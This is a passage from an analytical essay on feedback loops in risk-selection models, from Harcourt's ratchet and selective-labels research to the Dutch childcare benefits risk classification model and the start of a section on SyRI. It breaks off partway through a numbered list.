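The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt had earlier made a related argument about criminal profiling, which became known through Harcourt's book *Against Prediction* (2007). In *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (2003), Harcourt imagines a city where a minority makes up 25% of young men but 45% of offenders. Police stop 150,000 young men a year. At first they direct 45% of the stops at the minority, matching its share of offenders. After that, they set the minority's share of each year's stops to match its share of the previous year's new jail admissions.

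| Year | Minority share of stops | Minority share of new admissions | Offending rate at year's end, minority | Offending rate at year's end, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 67% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 82% | 90% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 90% | 93% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 93% | 94% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The minority's higher offending rate attracts more stops to the group and makes each of those stops more likely to find an offence. Harcourt calls the result a ratchet. In a passage from his book quoted by Diggit Magazine, he defines it as a growing gap between the make-up of the people who offend and that of the people with a criminal justice record.

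The claim is therefore about recorded populations. In the example, each extra prisoner means one fewer offender at large, so offending by the minority falls. By the end of the fifth year, the minority's offending rate is no higher than the majority's. It accounts for about a quarter of the offenders still at large but 94% of new admissions. Someone who knew only the jail figures would conclude that nearly all offenders came from the minority.

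Harcourt adds that the records would also become more lopsided if both groups offended equally, provided that police kept increasing the minority's share of stops. But the example's updating rule would not produce that increase. With equal offending rates, the minority's 45% of stops leads to 45% of admissions, and its share stays there. That is far above its 25% share of offenders, but like the expected split in the urn, it does not grow.

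The ratchet requires that police can catch only a small part of all offenders, that offending hardly responds to policing, and that there is no reliable measure of true offending apart from police data. Critics have disputed the last two conditions. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008) objects that the argument assumes no deterrence at all, and that the police make an obvious mistake by shifting stops gradually, since on their own assumptions they should target only the higher-offending group from the start. The second objection is a weak defense of the records, because police who did this would reach the 100 to 0 split even sooner.

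Barnes (2008), in *Against Judgment*, replies that the ratchet depends on "slavish reliance on biased data" and that an unbiased sample would stop it. Highway police could choose drivers by profile on some days and, on others, at random from those breaking a traffic rule, which nearly all drivers do. The random stops would show how often each group carries drugs. Harcourt agrees with much of this and argues in the book that only random sampling allows a fair comparison of offending rates. Unlike Barnes, he would abandon prediction altogether, partly because of a separate argument about deterrence that Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, considers proven within its model.

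Harcourt doubts that anyone could choose a sensible figure at which the police should fix the minority's share of stops. Past figures for the United States range from 23.1% in 1926 to 51.8% in 1991, and none is obviously the natural rate.

In a benefits agency, the recorded population is the people with a past correction on file. Dutch tax rules, for example, select returns partly because of corrections in earlier years. The more often officials check someone, the more chances that person has to receive a correction, which then leads to more checks. Harcourt also mentions US tax audits, but the ratchet should not work the same way there, because the Internal Revenue Service fits its main model to random audits.

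### False alarms fade, but missed errors do not

The police in Harcourt's example could have noticed their hit rate falling if they had counted unsuccessful stops as well as successful ones. Their stops led to 5,685 admissions in the second year but only 4,294 in the fifth, not far above the 4,125 that stops without profiling would have produced at the original offending rates.

The same applies to the urn, which counts errors but not reviews. Reviewers found 60 errors in 600 cases from group A and 40 in 400 from group B, so both groups have an error rate of 10%. A model trained on all reviewed cases, including those where the decision was right, can estimate these rates. Much of the feedback in these two examples would disappear if the agency used rates instead of counts.

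But using rates does not solve the whole problem. Suppose the true error rate is 10% in both groups and the agency starts with ten reviews of each. By chance, reviewers find three errors in group A and none in group B. The estimated rates are 30% and 0%, so the agency sends its next 500 reviews to group A. Reviewers there find about 50 more errors, and the estimate for group A falls to 53 out of 510, or 10.4%, which is close to the true rate. The estimate for group B is still 0%, so the next 500 reviews go to group A again.

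Even when 10% of a group's decisions are wrong, ten reviews have a 35% chance of finding no errors. In general, reviews of flagged cases reveal false alarms, which the model can learn from, but not the errors it failed to flag, so an estimate that is too low may never improve.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same asymmetry in lending. If loan officers approve an application that an AI system would have rejected, repayment data show which decision was right, but if they reject one that the system would have approved, no loan is made and there are no repayment data to check.

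Even false alarms become less common only if the agency records the reviews that found nothing and uses them in training. It must also avoid treating unreviewed decisions as correct. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) examines this practice in medicine, where some researchers train models on hospital data that count patients without a test result as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, the model learns to predict illness less often in that group.

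Counting unreviewed decisions as correct can greatly distort error rates. If 10% of decisions are wrong in each of two groups, and officials review half of the decisions in one group but only a twentieth in the other, the apparent error rates are 5% and 0.5%.

Chang and Wiens repair such data without new tests by estimating the missing outcomes, taking into account each patient's chance of being tested. Their method reduced the bias in simulations and in a sepsis task built on real clinical data. But it cannot learn anything about patients who have no chance of being tested, and a strict risk threshold gives unflagged cases no chance of review.

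### Selective labels and the choice of a new model

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this kind of missing evidence "selective labels". In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person. Selective labels skew the training data and also make it difficult to judge whether a new model would be better than the old one.

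Suppose an agency's new risk model would flag 1,000 cases. The old model had already flagged 700 of them, and reviewers found errors in 210. No one has reviewed the other 300. The new model's hit rate is 21% if none of those 300 contains an error, and 51% if all of them do. The agency can narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of the 300, but it can't do so from the existing files alone without further assumptions.

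D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) made such limits precise. They also showed that a randomised trial can reveal which of two review procedures misses more errors, even when the number missed by each is unknown. If an agency randomly assigns half its cases to each procedure, both halves should contain about the same number of errors. If the first procedure then finds 60 more errors than the second, the second must have missed about 60 more.

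In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose between versions of an image classifier when labels are scarce. They derive a formula for the loss that results from choosing with a biased selection of labelled cases. If the bias favours the worse of two versions and is larger than the true difference between the two, additional labels make the wrong choice more certain.

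Suppose a new model is 2 percentage points more accurate than the old one, but the selection of reviewed cases favours the old one by 3 points. If a single comparison has a standard deviation of 50 points, the agency picks the worse model 58% of the time with 100 reviews and 98% of the time with 10,000. With unbiased selection, it would pick the worse model 34% of the time with 100 reviews and almost never with 10,000.

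*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard methods for correcting biased samples often fail with selective labels, even if the data include everything that influenced the selection. It proposes using experts' consistent judgements to fill in some of the missing labels. This would help an agency if its experienced officials rightly agree that certain cases need no review, but it would also build any mistake they share into the model.

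### Algorithmic censoring

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) defines a group as censored if every successive model gives its members a negative prediction, so that the system never observes their outcomes. In lending, members of such a group never get a loan, and in a benefits agency their cases are never reviewed. The lack of review helps people who are overpaid but harms those who are underpaid.

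A type of error can be missing from the training data in the same way. The holiday pay mistake in world B affected only people with low scores, so it would never enter the data, however often the agency retrained the model.

The researchers simulated a lender over 12 rounds, with 100 new applicants in each. One group made up 15% of the population, and the initial data contained none of its good borrowers. In the first scenario, the lender approved 0% of this group, compared with 59% when it started from representative data. Retraining did not help, because the group supplied no new data without approvals.

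The lender would not have seen the problem in its own figures. The study measures accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the data it had collected, the censored system scored 0.795, slightly better than the 0.779 of the system without censoring. On the whole population, the censored system scored only 0.671, while the system without censoring scored 0.777.

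Chien and colleagues also describe three causes other than skewed initial data: poor data quality, changes in how an organisation uses a model, and shifts in the population. In their example of poor data, 70% of a group are good borrowers, but the records wrongly show 40% of those as bad. The apparent share of good borrowers falls to 42%, below the 50% needed for approval, so the group is refused loans. Reviewers who overlook errors in unfamiliar kinds of cases could have the same effect on an agency's data.

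A temporary change can also have lasting effects. In one simulation, the lender used a stricter approval threshold in the first round only, but every later model rejected the entire group. An agency short of staff might similarly raise its threshold for a year. The risk of a lasting effect would be greatest if the agency trained only on recent reviews, because older evidence about the group would soon drop out of the training data.

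The simplest remedy is to approve some rejected applicants at random. Approving 1% of them raised accuracy on the whole population from 0.671 to 0.738 in the same scenario. This works slowly for small groups. With 100 rejections per round, a 1% rate gives one random approval, so a group that makes up 1% of rejected applicants gets one every 100 rounds on average. An agency that randomly reviewed 1% of 98,000 unflagged decisions a year would still see only about ten cases from a group that size.

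The study also tests telling rejected applicants what they could change to get approval. An agency could take a comparable step by letting claimants request a review. That could bring in people who suspect they were underpaid, but few who suspect they were overpaid.

### Learning from low scores

In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) consider an insurer that updates its fraud model after every investigation. The model estimates how much each characteristic of a claim adds to the risk of fraud. They prove that the insurer can use the ordinary updating formula, with no special weights, as long as it chooses claims based only on what it has already observed.

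Weighting was essential in the urn because the urn only counts recorded errors. The insurer's model instead estimates the probability of fraud given a claim's characteristics. If those characteristics capture everything relevant and the model has the right mathematical form, investigating one kind of claim more often does not by itself distort the estimate.

The insurer still needs to investigate a variety of claims. If it always investigates those with the highest scores, it may see only large claims from people with many earlier claims. It then learns how common fraud is among those claims, but not how much each factor contributes to the risk. In simulations, this strategy could fail to find the factors' true weights no matter how long it ran.

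Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted risk. A claim with a score of 20% is then ten times as likely to be investigated as one with a score of 2%, but neither is excluded. With this method, the model appeared to learn the correct weights. The evidence is limited to simulations in which the model had the right form, and the researchers only conjecture the general conditions for success.

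Targeted labels can still be useful if they target uncertain cases rather than high-risk ones. In one of Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, accuracy rose by 1.79 percentage points when the labelled inputs were those on which two versions of a model disagreed most, compared with 0.94 when the inputs were chosen at random. An agency could similarly review cases on which its old and new models disagree, but this would not uncover errors that both models make.

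A large enough check of flagged and unflagged cases can also show which kind of mistake deserves more attention. Farahat tested a two-stage method for this on AI-labelled records. In one test, where most mistakes were false alarms, a pilot of 400 records contained only four missed cases, too few for the method to reach a result. With a pilot of 1,500 records, the method correctly directed the second stage to flagged records.

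### When the errors change

A model that starts out accurate can become biased through drift, a change over time in the cases or in what makes a decision wrong. Suppose a new rule raised the share of wrong decisions among unflagged cases from 1% to 5%. The agency's targeted reviews of flagged cases would find 1,200 errors both before and after the change. The training data would look the same, so the retrained model would too.

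Chien and colleagues simulated a related problem for a lender, in which one characteristic of a group differed greatly between the initial data and later applicants. The lender kept rejecting the whole group through every round of retraining. Accuracy on the whole population was 0.614, though the lender would have estimated 0.787 from its own data. Without the shift, accuracy on the whole population was 0.756.

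Regular checks outside the flagged group can detect such changes. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, periodic labels showed when earlier evidence was out of date and helped the system recover. Old labels reduced the need for new ones only while the relationships in the data stayed stable.

An agency therefore has to be careful about combining samples from different years. A random sample of 500 unflagged cases should contain about 5 errors in world A and 25 in world B. If the agency pooled the first sample from world B with four earlier ones from world A, it would have about 45 errors in 2,500 cases, an error rate of 1.8%, when the current rate is 5%.

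## The Dutch childcare benefits risk classification model

For more than six years, Toeslagen, the benefits branch of the Dutch tax authority, used a risk classification model to pick childcare and rent benefit cases for human review. It trained later versions of the model on the results, which created a feedback loop of this kind. During the same years, Toeslagen stopped or reclaimed thousands of parents' childcare benefits, often over a small mistake or a missing document, in what became known as the childcare benefits scandal.

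Much of the public knowledge of the model comes from papers that parliament demanded afterwards. When Amnesty International criticised the model in October 2021, a member of parliament asked the government to publish it. The state secretary for finance replied that there was no automatic way to turn the software into readable documents, and instead sent a written explanation with more than seventy documents. That explanation, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), warned that the set might be incomplete because staff had not kept most of the documents in central archives.

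### The monthly run

From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen ran the model once a month, shortly before it paid out. Before each run, its main software drafted a decision on each application or change. The model then scored every draft from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

Officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring cases as staffing allowed. A second filter removed some cases, such as those of people whose objection the agency was already handling. The filter let through only new applications and changes that would raise the benefit, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling GEB* (2021), a data protection assessment that the agency adopted only after it had abandoned the model. This process would therefore not have selected a parent who reported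 a change that cut the benefit too far.

Selection delayed the payment. Existing recipients kept their old amount but had to wait for the increase. New applicants got nothing until the review was over, which sometimes took months and could leave them in financial trouble. In an example agency staff drew up in 2018, a claimant who applied on 12 April and had to send in documents received the first payment on 20 July.

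The agency calculated the score with a scorecard. It divided each indicator, such as the distance between home and the childcare centre, into ranges, and used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, to set the points for each range. For example, parents who paid only a small part of the childcare costs got a higher score because reviewers had found errors more often in such cases. Other indicators included income, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and debts to the agency. The use of debts resembles Harcourt's ratchet, because a correction could leave a parent with a debt that then counted in later scores.

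According to the state secretary, the reviewers saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. But Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's instruction for reviewers, *Behandelvoorschrift 'Risicoselectie – Vraagbrief'* (2014), opens by telling them that the application or change has been judged risky. Hiding the score does little to keep reviewers neutral if they know that every file they receive was selected for its high score.

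### Where the training cases came from

The data protection assessment lists five sources of training cases.

| Source | How the agency labelled the cases | How the cases were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Cases collected by hand from May 2013 | Right or wrong | In various ways, not always recorded |
| Results of human review | Right or wrong, depending on how much the benefit changed | Selected for review, many of them by the model |
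| Pilots with a "green lane" for safe cases, 2016 | Right | Staff judged that the case needed no further checks |
| A list kept by the intensive supervision teams | Wrong | Staff had concluded that the claimant broke the rules on purpose |
| Awards for 2017 that nobody had reviewed | Right | A stratified sample of awards that hardly changed at the final settlement |

The first source was the weakest, although it made up a substantial part of the training data. Staff lacked good examples of correct claims when they built the model, so they took people who had not reported any changes for a long time and labelled all their claims correct without checking them. The assessment describes the quality of the cases from 2013 as uneven, and the agency later stopped using them.

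Suspicion of fraud also affected which cases entered the training data. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a second letter to parliament dated 8 December, disclosed that the first training set included checked and corrected cases from the forerunner of the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a fraud register. About half the people whom Toeslagen entered in the FSV also ended up on a watch list, and the ministry could not explain why only some did. Officials reviewed every application or change from people on the watch list, often for years, and the agency trained the model on the outcomes for as long as it was in use.

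The agency then used cases that the model itself had flagged. It kept every case in which the reviewer had changed nothing or made a significant correction, and left out those with small corrections.

The model therefore met the main conditions for a lasting bias. The agency had some outcomes for cases outside the flagged group, but how much these could help correct any bias depends on how the agency had chosen and labelled those cases.

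### How many cases were random

In the November letter, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that over the years staff had also assessed randomly selected applications. It gave no number or dates. The five sources in the data protection assessment also do not include a separate stream of random reviews, so the size of the random selection is unknown.

The closest match is the sample for 2017. Toeslagen had few examples of correct claims, so it picked out awards whose provisional and final amounts barely differed and drew a sample from them, stratified to match the whole population on a number of background characteristics. The agency added all of these cases to the training data as correct claims, without any official reviewing them.

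This sample could give the model examples of ordinary claims, but it could not reveal missed errors. The agency had removed awards that changed at the final settlement before it drew the sample, and any case with an error that the settlement missed entered the sample with the wrong label. A random sample helps to find missed errors only if somebody reviews the cases in it.

By September 2018, the agency's staff described the training data as almost entirely feedback on patterns the model had already learned. There can't have been enough random reviews by then to change that.

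Each month, before the final run, Toeslagen staff also reviewed a sample of the flagged cases and judged whether they really were risky. For childcare they considered, among other things, whether the number of hours was high and how it compared with the parent's income. In the example given in the assessment, they agreed with the model in 98% of 49 cases. But they relied on much the same signs as the model. Like the SVB's draws within a risk profile, the check provided no information about the other applications, because staff reviewed only flagged cases.

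### The memo of 11 September 2018

Agency staff looked back on five years of the model in an internal memo to management (Toeslagen, 2018). Managers had asked why the agency was reviewing fewer cases and recovering less money while each review took longer.

The share of applications scoring above 0.8 had been shrinking since 2014, and the staff traced most of the decline to changes in the model's training cases. The agency had often attributed the decline to fraud becoming harder, partly because of the model. To test this explanation, the staff ran older versions of the model on the current claimants. The older versions classified more applications as high-risk than the current version did. Since the claimants were the same, the difference had to come from the model.

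The staff found that the right examples had become much more like the wrong ones, which had hardly changed. They illustrated this with the number of days for which a claim was backdated, and reported the same shift for several other indicators that had often triggered selection.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 60% of the wrong claims in the first training set are backdated but only 10% of the right ones. Backdating is six times as common among wrong claims as among right ones, so the model gives it many points. Reviewers now mostly see backdated claims, and find that a third of them are right. The agency adds these to its examples of right claims, until 40% of the right examples are backdated. Backdating is now only one and a half times as common among the wrong examples, so it earns few points, even though the claimants have not changed.

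As a result, according to the memo, scores above 0.7 became rarer, and more of the incorrect applications scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Reviews of applications in this range found errors fairly often. The staff concluded that the agency's division of cases into green, orange and red groups no longer fitted the model's scores.

The feedback loop therefore made the risk scores less distinct rather than simply driving them further apart. Unlike the urn model of Ensign and colleagues, Toeslagen's records included reviews that found no errors, so false alarms weakened the indicators that had caused them. But the model still got almost no information about other kinds of errors, so it did not learn new patterns as the old ones weakened.

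The decline may have another cause, which the memo does not discuss. The first examples of correct claims included people who had reported no changes for a long time, and their claims are easy to tell from suspicious ones. The early model may therefore have been overconfident, and the later, weaker separation between correct and incorrect claims may have been partly a correction. The staff did not report how many of the extra high-risk cases found by the older versions were wrong, so the comparison doesn't prove that the older versions were better. However, the high hit rate among claims with middling scores suggests that the newer version underrated the risk of many incorrect claims.

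Managers got little warning from the hit rate. It fell for several years, then rose slightly in 2018, mainly because the agency had fewer reviewers and gave them only the highest-scoring cases. A pilot had also compared rent claims with landlords' data in advance, which removed a tenth of the rent cases that would not have led to a correction.

### The proposal to review low-risk cases

The staff offered the managers three options. One was to use the model only to detect fraud and leave ordinary mistakes out of the training data. That would probably have raised the hit rate, but the staff warned that the agency would know less about the risky applications it missed. Another was to use the model to prevent every wrong award and train it on all the new kinds of error that reviews found.

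The staff recommended a third plan. For rent benefit, the agency would review the 1,000 riskiest new applications and changes each month, plus 300 cases that the model did not classify as risky. For childcare benefit, the numbers would be 500 and 150. The staff called the extra cases validation cases and expected to find new risks by reviewing them. Childcare benefit would have had 1,800 validation cases a year, nearly as many as the 2,000 random reviews in the example of worlds A and B.

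The memo did not specify that the agency should draw the validation cases at random, and it left a working group to decide how officials should handle them. If staff had picked low-scoring cases that looked odd, the results would not have shown how common missed errors were.

The plan would also have taken a lot of staff time. It called for 1,950 reviews a month, while the model had led to an average of about 1,300 a month between 2014 and 2019. A rent review took more than three and a half hours and a childcare review more than seven, so the validation cases alone would have taken over 2,000 hours a month, and the whole plan over 9,000. The team that was the obvious choice to lead the changes had already said that it lacked the staff and skills.

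No published record shows that Toeslagen carried out the plan, and later documents suggest it did not. The Ministerie van Financiën's data protection assessment does not mention validation cases among the sources of training data. It reports that staff seldom had time to draw samples and that, by March 2021, they had not retrained the model for a year. In the November 2021 letter, the state secretary called the 2018 memo a first attempt to reflect on the model's purpose and results, and said the agency did not really do so until the end of 2019. By then the agency had moved the reviewers to a backlog of objections and complaints, and it never ran the model again.

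### Whom the model selected

In an April 2022 analysis for parliament, Toeslagen compared the people whom the model had selected and officials had reviewed with everyone receiving the same benefit. The comparison covers 2015 to 2019 because the agency could no longer retrieve the indicator scores for 2014 and had even less data for 2013.

| | Selected for review | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare: no Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
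| Childcare: has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Childcare: applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Rent: no Dutch nationality | 31% | 7% |
| Rent: average household income | €8,971 | €16,036 |
| Rent: average debt to the agency | €4,450 | €947 |

Based on these shares, a childcare benefit recipient without Dutch nationality was roughly six times as likely to be selected as one with it. The ratio for rent benefit was about the same. Part of the gap may reflect who filed applications, because the model's reviews covered only new and changed claims, while the comparison group also included people with unchanged claims. The agency added that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so have the most to repay if something is wrong.

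These figures cover only who was selected for review, so they don't show whether claims by people without Dutch nationality were wrong more often. The review results don't show this either, because officials had reviewed so few people with low scores.

Toeslagen included nationality as an indicator in the model in 2013 because of a recent fraud case involving Bulgarians, and because staff had the impression that people without Dutch nationality made more mistakes in their applications. The indicator recorded only whether someone was Dutch, so a person with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator that year. After hearing the agency's explanation, the deputy concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

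The indicator's weight in the model then fell. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the model received more and more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, so not having Dutch nationality became a weaker predictor of errors. Better help for applicants, including in other languages, may have contributed. Toeslagen removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

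This is what one would expect if false alarms fade over time, and it counts against the simplest version of the claim that the loop kept strengthening its own bias. But an indicator can also lose weight because another one captures the same information. The state secretary explained in the Ministerie van Financiën's December letter that a new indicator could make an old one irrelevant. One indicator that may have had this effect was the age of a person's citizen service number, which the agency used to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The median age of these numbers was 2 years among those selected for childcare review and 28 years among all recipients.

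The disparity remained after nationality was removed from the childcare model. In November 2019 the agency looked at the people with the 1,000 highest childcare scores in an earlier month that year, when the model no longer used nationality. About 21% of them were not Dutch, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Some of the 1,000 would not have reached a reviewer, because the second filter came later, but the 21% figure is almost the same as the average for 2015 to 2019.

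The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in the model had been unlawful and discriminatory. It found the indicator unnecessary because the agency could have used less intrusive means. In 2021 it fined the finance minister. The ruling did not cover another indicator, the age of the citizen service number. The government reported that indicator to the authority in April 2022, as the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) records.

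### What counted as an error

In January 2024, Belastingdienst/Toeslagen published the outcomes of 92,882 reviews that followed selection by the model between 2014 and 2019, in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

| Outcome of the review | Rent benefit | Childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 26,069 (39%) | 10,181 (39%) |
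| Lowered | 19,186 (29%) | 6,155 (24%) |
| Unchanged | 17,380 (26%) | 7,866 (30%) |
| Raised | 4,115 (6%) | 1,813 (7%) |
| All reviews | 66,828 | 26,054 |

The four outcomes add up to slightly less than the totals. Two thirds of all reviews ended with a lower benefit or none at all. The average childcare award under review was €9,971, and the average change was a cut of €4,488.

The model's strong apparent performance in finding wrong claims may be misleading, because a reviewer could record an error without establishing that the claimant had received too much. Officials sent 18,306 letters asking childcare claimants for documents, and in 7,946 cases (43%) they received none. According to the 2018 memo, reviewers rejected the whole application if documents were missing, often without looking at what else the agency knew about the person.

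Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, published in December 2024, reports on a sample of 100 files of childcare claimants whose benefit had stopped after the model selected them. Reviewers had asked for documents in 92 cases. In 88 of these, the parent sent nothing or not everything, and the agency sent a reminder in only 6. The correct legal procedure was to send a reminder and wait for the new deadline before stopping the benefit.

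If those files were typical, papers were missing for about 9,000 of the 16,336 childcare awards that reviewers stopped or lowered. Some of the parents affected were surely not entitled to the money and may have kept silent for that reason, but others may have been entitled to all of it. Of the 100 parents in the sample, 30 objected or asked the agency to reconsider, and 21 of them succeeded.

Until late 2019, the agency applied the law so strictly that even a parent with complete paperwork could lose the entire benefit for failing to pay a small part of their own share of the childcare costs. In such cases the reviewer recorded a real mistake, but the correction was far larger than the mistake.

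Quality control pushed reviewers towards rejecting claims. According to Toeslagen's memo, a reviewer might check two years of a claim, find one in order, and reject the other because documents were missing. Quality controllers approved such decisions, but a reviewer who left the claim alone risked a bad mark. Reviewers did not run that risk by asking for too many documents. The memo also stated that the teams had grown out of anti-fraud work and still treated claimants as fraudsters, although most errors were unintentional.

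The agency used these outcomes to train the model. It labelled a reviewed case right or wrong according to how much the benefit had changed, so it counted a claim as wrong even if the benefit had stopped only because a letter went unanswered. The model was therefore learning, to some extent, to predict who would not answer letters.

Random review by the same standard would have repeated this fault. Suppose that 5% of claims in a random sample are wrong and that 20% of claimants do not send the documents. If reviewers reject every claim without documents and correctly find errors in 5% of the remaining 80%, they record errors in 20% + 4% = 24% of cases, almost five times the true rate.

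Counting missing documents as errors could also make a biased model look fair. Suppose the true error rate is 5% in two groups, but 30% of one group and 15% of the other fail to respond, perhaps because the first group includes more people who read little Dutch. Reviewers would record errors in about 34% of the first group's cases and 19% of the second's. A model that gave the first group higher scores would then seem right. To avoid this, the agency would have had to record missing documents separately from proven errors, send reminders, and look for the facts elsewhere, for example by telephoning the childcare centre.

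### The model's part in the scandal

The model was one of several ways parents could be selected for a harsh review. Toeslagen had a separate procedure, called "high benefit, high risk", for childcare awards above a certain amount. The agency also checked particular groups, such as people who had moved in with a partner, and reviewed every application from people on the watch list. In what it called the CAF approach, a team investigated suspected fraud involving an intermediary, usually a childcare provider, and the agency could then review the parents who used that provider.

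The routes were partly connected. In December 2021 the state secretary told parliament that the CAF approach had not used the model. In April 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën corrected this, saying that the agency had added risk scores to the assessments of a screening team that helped to start CAF investigations. The agency had also used the scores to choose addresses for joint projects with other authorities, and in its own inquiries into people named in connection with terrorist financing. In 2023 the consultancy PwC examined the use of the scores in the joint projects and found that it had not directly caused the agency to stop or correct benefits.

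The agency's figures give a rough idea of how many people selected by the model were also victims of the scandal. Of the 80,009 people the model selected, 5,439 (7%) were later recognised as victims by the organisation that compensates parents. But most of the 80,009 had been selected for rent benefit, while the compensation is mainly for parents harmed by checks on childcare benefit. Of the 20,022 people selected for childcare benefit, 4,451 (22%) were recognised as victims.

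Neither percentage shows how many people the model harmed. A recognised victim may have suffered from a different review in another year. Some people who lost money after selection may never have sought compensation, and those who lost only rent benefit had little reason to apply.

In the December 2024 study, Dienst Toeslagen, as the agency was by then called, examined whether officials had treated people more harshly when the model selected them than when they were selected in another way. It took 600 childcare cases and 600 rent cases that the model had selected, and compared each set with 600 cases selected in another way. Officials who had not previously handled the model's cases read the files and recorded each step, and two outside professors checked the design and the results.

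For childcare, the comparison cases came from the procedure for high awards. The two sets looked much alike, but reviewers sent reminders to 71 of the 221 people selected by the model who had not fully answered a letter, compared with 14 of 197 such people in the comparison set. They telephoned the claimant or someone else in 96 cases from the model and 77 from the comparison set. Excluding a subgroup chosen because its members were recognised victims, 146 of 500 people selected by the model were victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison set.

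After a review, officials could mark a person so that every later application or change also went to an official. Here the difference went the other way, with officials marking people in 233 of the 600 childcare cases from the model and in 186 of the others. These marks seldom led to a new request for documents, but they are another way one selection could lead to the next.

The comparison failed for rent benefit because the agency had chosen a comparison group of people whom it had recently checked and marked for further review. Officials often already had all the information they needed, so they requested documents in only 12 of those 600 cases, compared with 423 of the 600 from the model.

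The study concluded that there was no sign of harsher treatment after selection by the model. The evidence for childcare supports this, but the comparison is with another group that the agency considered high-risk. The study did not ask whether the decisions were correct or whether the model had selected the right people. If reviews were equally harsh regardless of what led to them, selection was what mattered, and the model selected single parents, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality far more often than others. Although the strict rules and the rejections did not come from the model, its selections determined who would be exposed to them, for tens of thousands of people.

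### Criticism and what came after

Amnesty International's report described the use of nationality as racial profiling and the model as a black box, partly because the officials who reviewed a case did not know why the model had chosen it. This criticism is in tension with the advice to hide scores from reviewers. An official who doesn't know what looked wrong may ask for every possible document, and the claimant can't clear up a suspicion that nobody has explained. An agency could address this by showing reviewers the reason only after they have formed a first judgement.

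The parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy also criticized the model in its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht*. According to the agency's summary, the inquiry found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias, and that its use violated the right to equal treatment. It objected that the agency had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. The staff had made a similar point in 2018, when they wrote that a process designed for fraudsters was mostly catching people who had made mistakes.

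In the analysis of April 2022, Toeslagen concluded that random samples, control groups or both could improve work with such a model. It also called for better record-keeping and for regular contact between the specialists who build a model and the officials who review its selections. Three and a half years earlier, its staff had proposed monthly reviews of cases that the model classified as safe. The 2022 conclusion contained no numbers and did not address how strict the reviewers of a random sample should be.

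Meanwhile, the agency had begun work on a different kind of model for rent benefit. The new model uses fixed warning signs chosen by staff, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, instead of the old examples of right and wrong claims. It does not adjust the weight of these signs to past results. Reviewers know why a case was selected and tell the claimant. The agency tried the model on 500 rent claims in 2021. Because the model isn't retrained, it can't pick up a bias from its own selections, but it still finds only the kinds of problem that staff thought of in advance.

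In May 2023 the agency adopted safeguards for all such tools. Dienst Toeslagen's *Kader met waarborgen voor selectie-instrumenten* (2023) requires it to consider whether a method suits its purpose, whether the law allows it, and whether its use continues to match that purpose. By December 2024 the agency was running a second pilot of a model for rent benefit, which was not yet in regular use. It had ruled out using the old model again except for research. The government had still not decided whether to compensate people for having been selected by the old model. In 2026 childcare claims can still go to an official for supervision, according to the agency's entry in the Algorithm Register.

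## SyRI and feedback from flagged cases only

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) also scored people on fixed warning signs that officials had chosen. Dutch agencies used it in five projects between 2015 and 2019 to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. By the government's account, the software did not learn from past cases by itself. Officials had to evaluate the model after each project and could change it, so any feedback from past cases depended on their changes.

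The agencies had a legal reason to target. Their Waterproof project, which started in 2005, compared the water use of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with their recorded living situation. The data protection authority of the time objected. According to *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the inquiry report by the lower house (Tweede Kamer) that also criticised the childcare model, the authority wrote in a 2006 note that agencies could not check just anyone and had to base the choice on a risk analysis. They could link files if they had a well-founded selection profile. The note was about linking files rather than sampling, but read strictly it leaves little room for a random sample, because officials do not choose people for one based on anything about them.

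Government investigators tried to develop such profiles between 2008 and 2010, but concluded in their final report that the profiles had no statistical value for predicting fraud. The agencies kept using the project's software to link files, and a successor called SARI ran in seventeen neighbourhood projects. SyRI, the next version, got a legal basis in 2014, after both houses of parliament passed the bill without debate.

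### From a neighbourhood to a risk report

The procedure is set out in a decree, which the official bulletin Staatsblad published as *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014). In practice a project went as follows:

1. Two or more agencies, such as a municipality, UWV and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI in a chosen area. They specified the data, the warning signs and the risk model.
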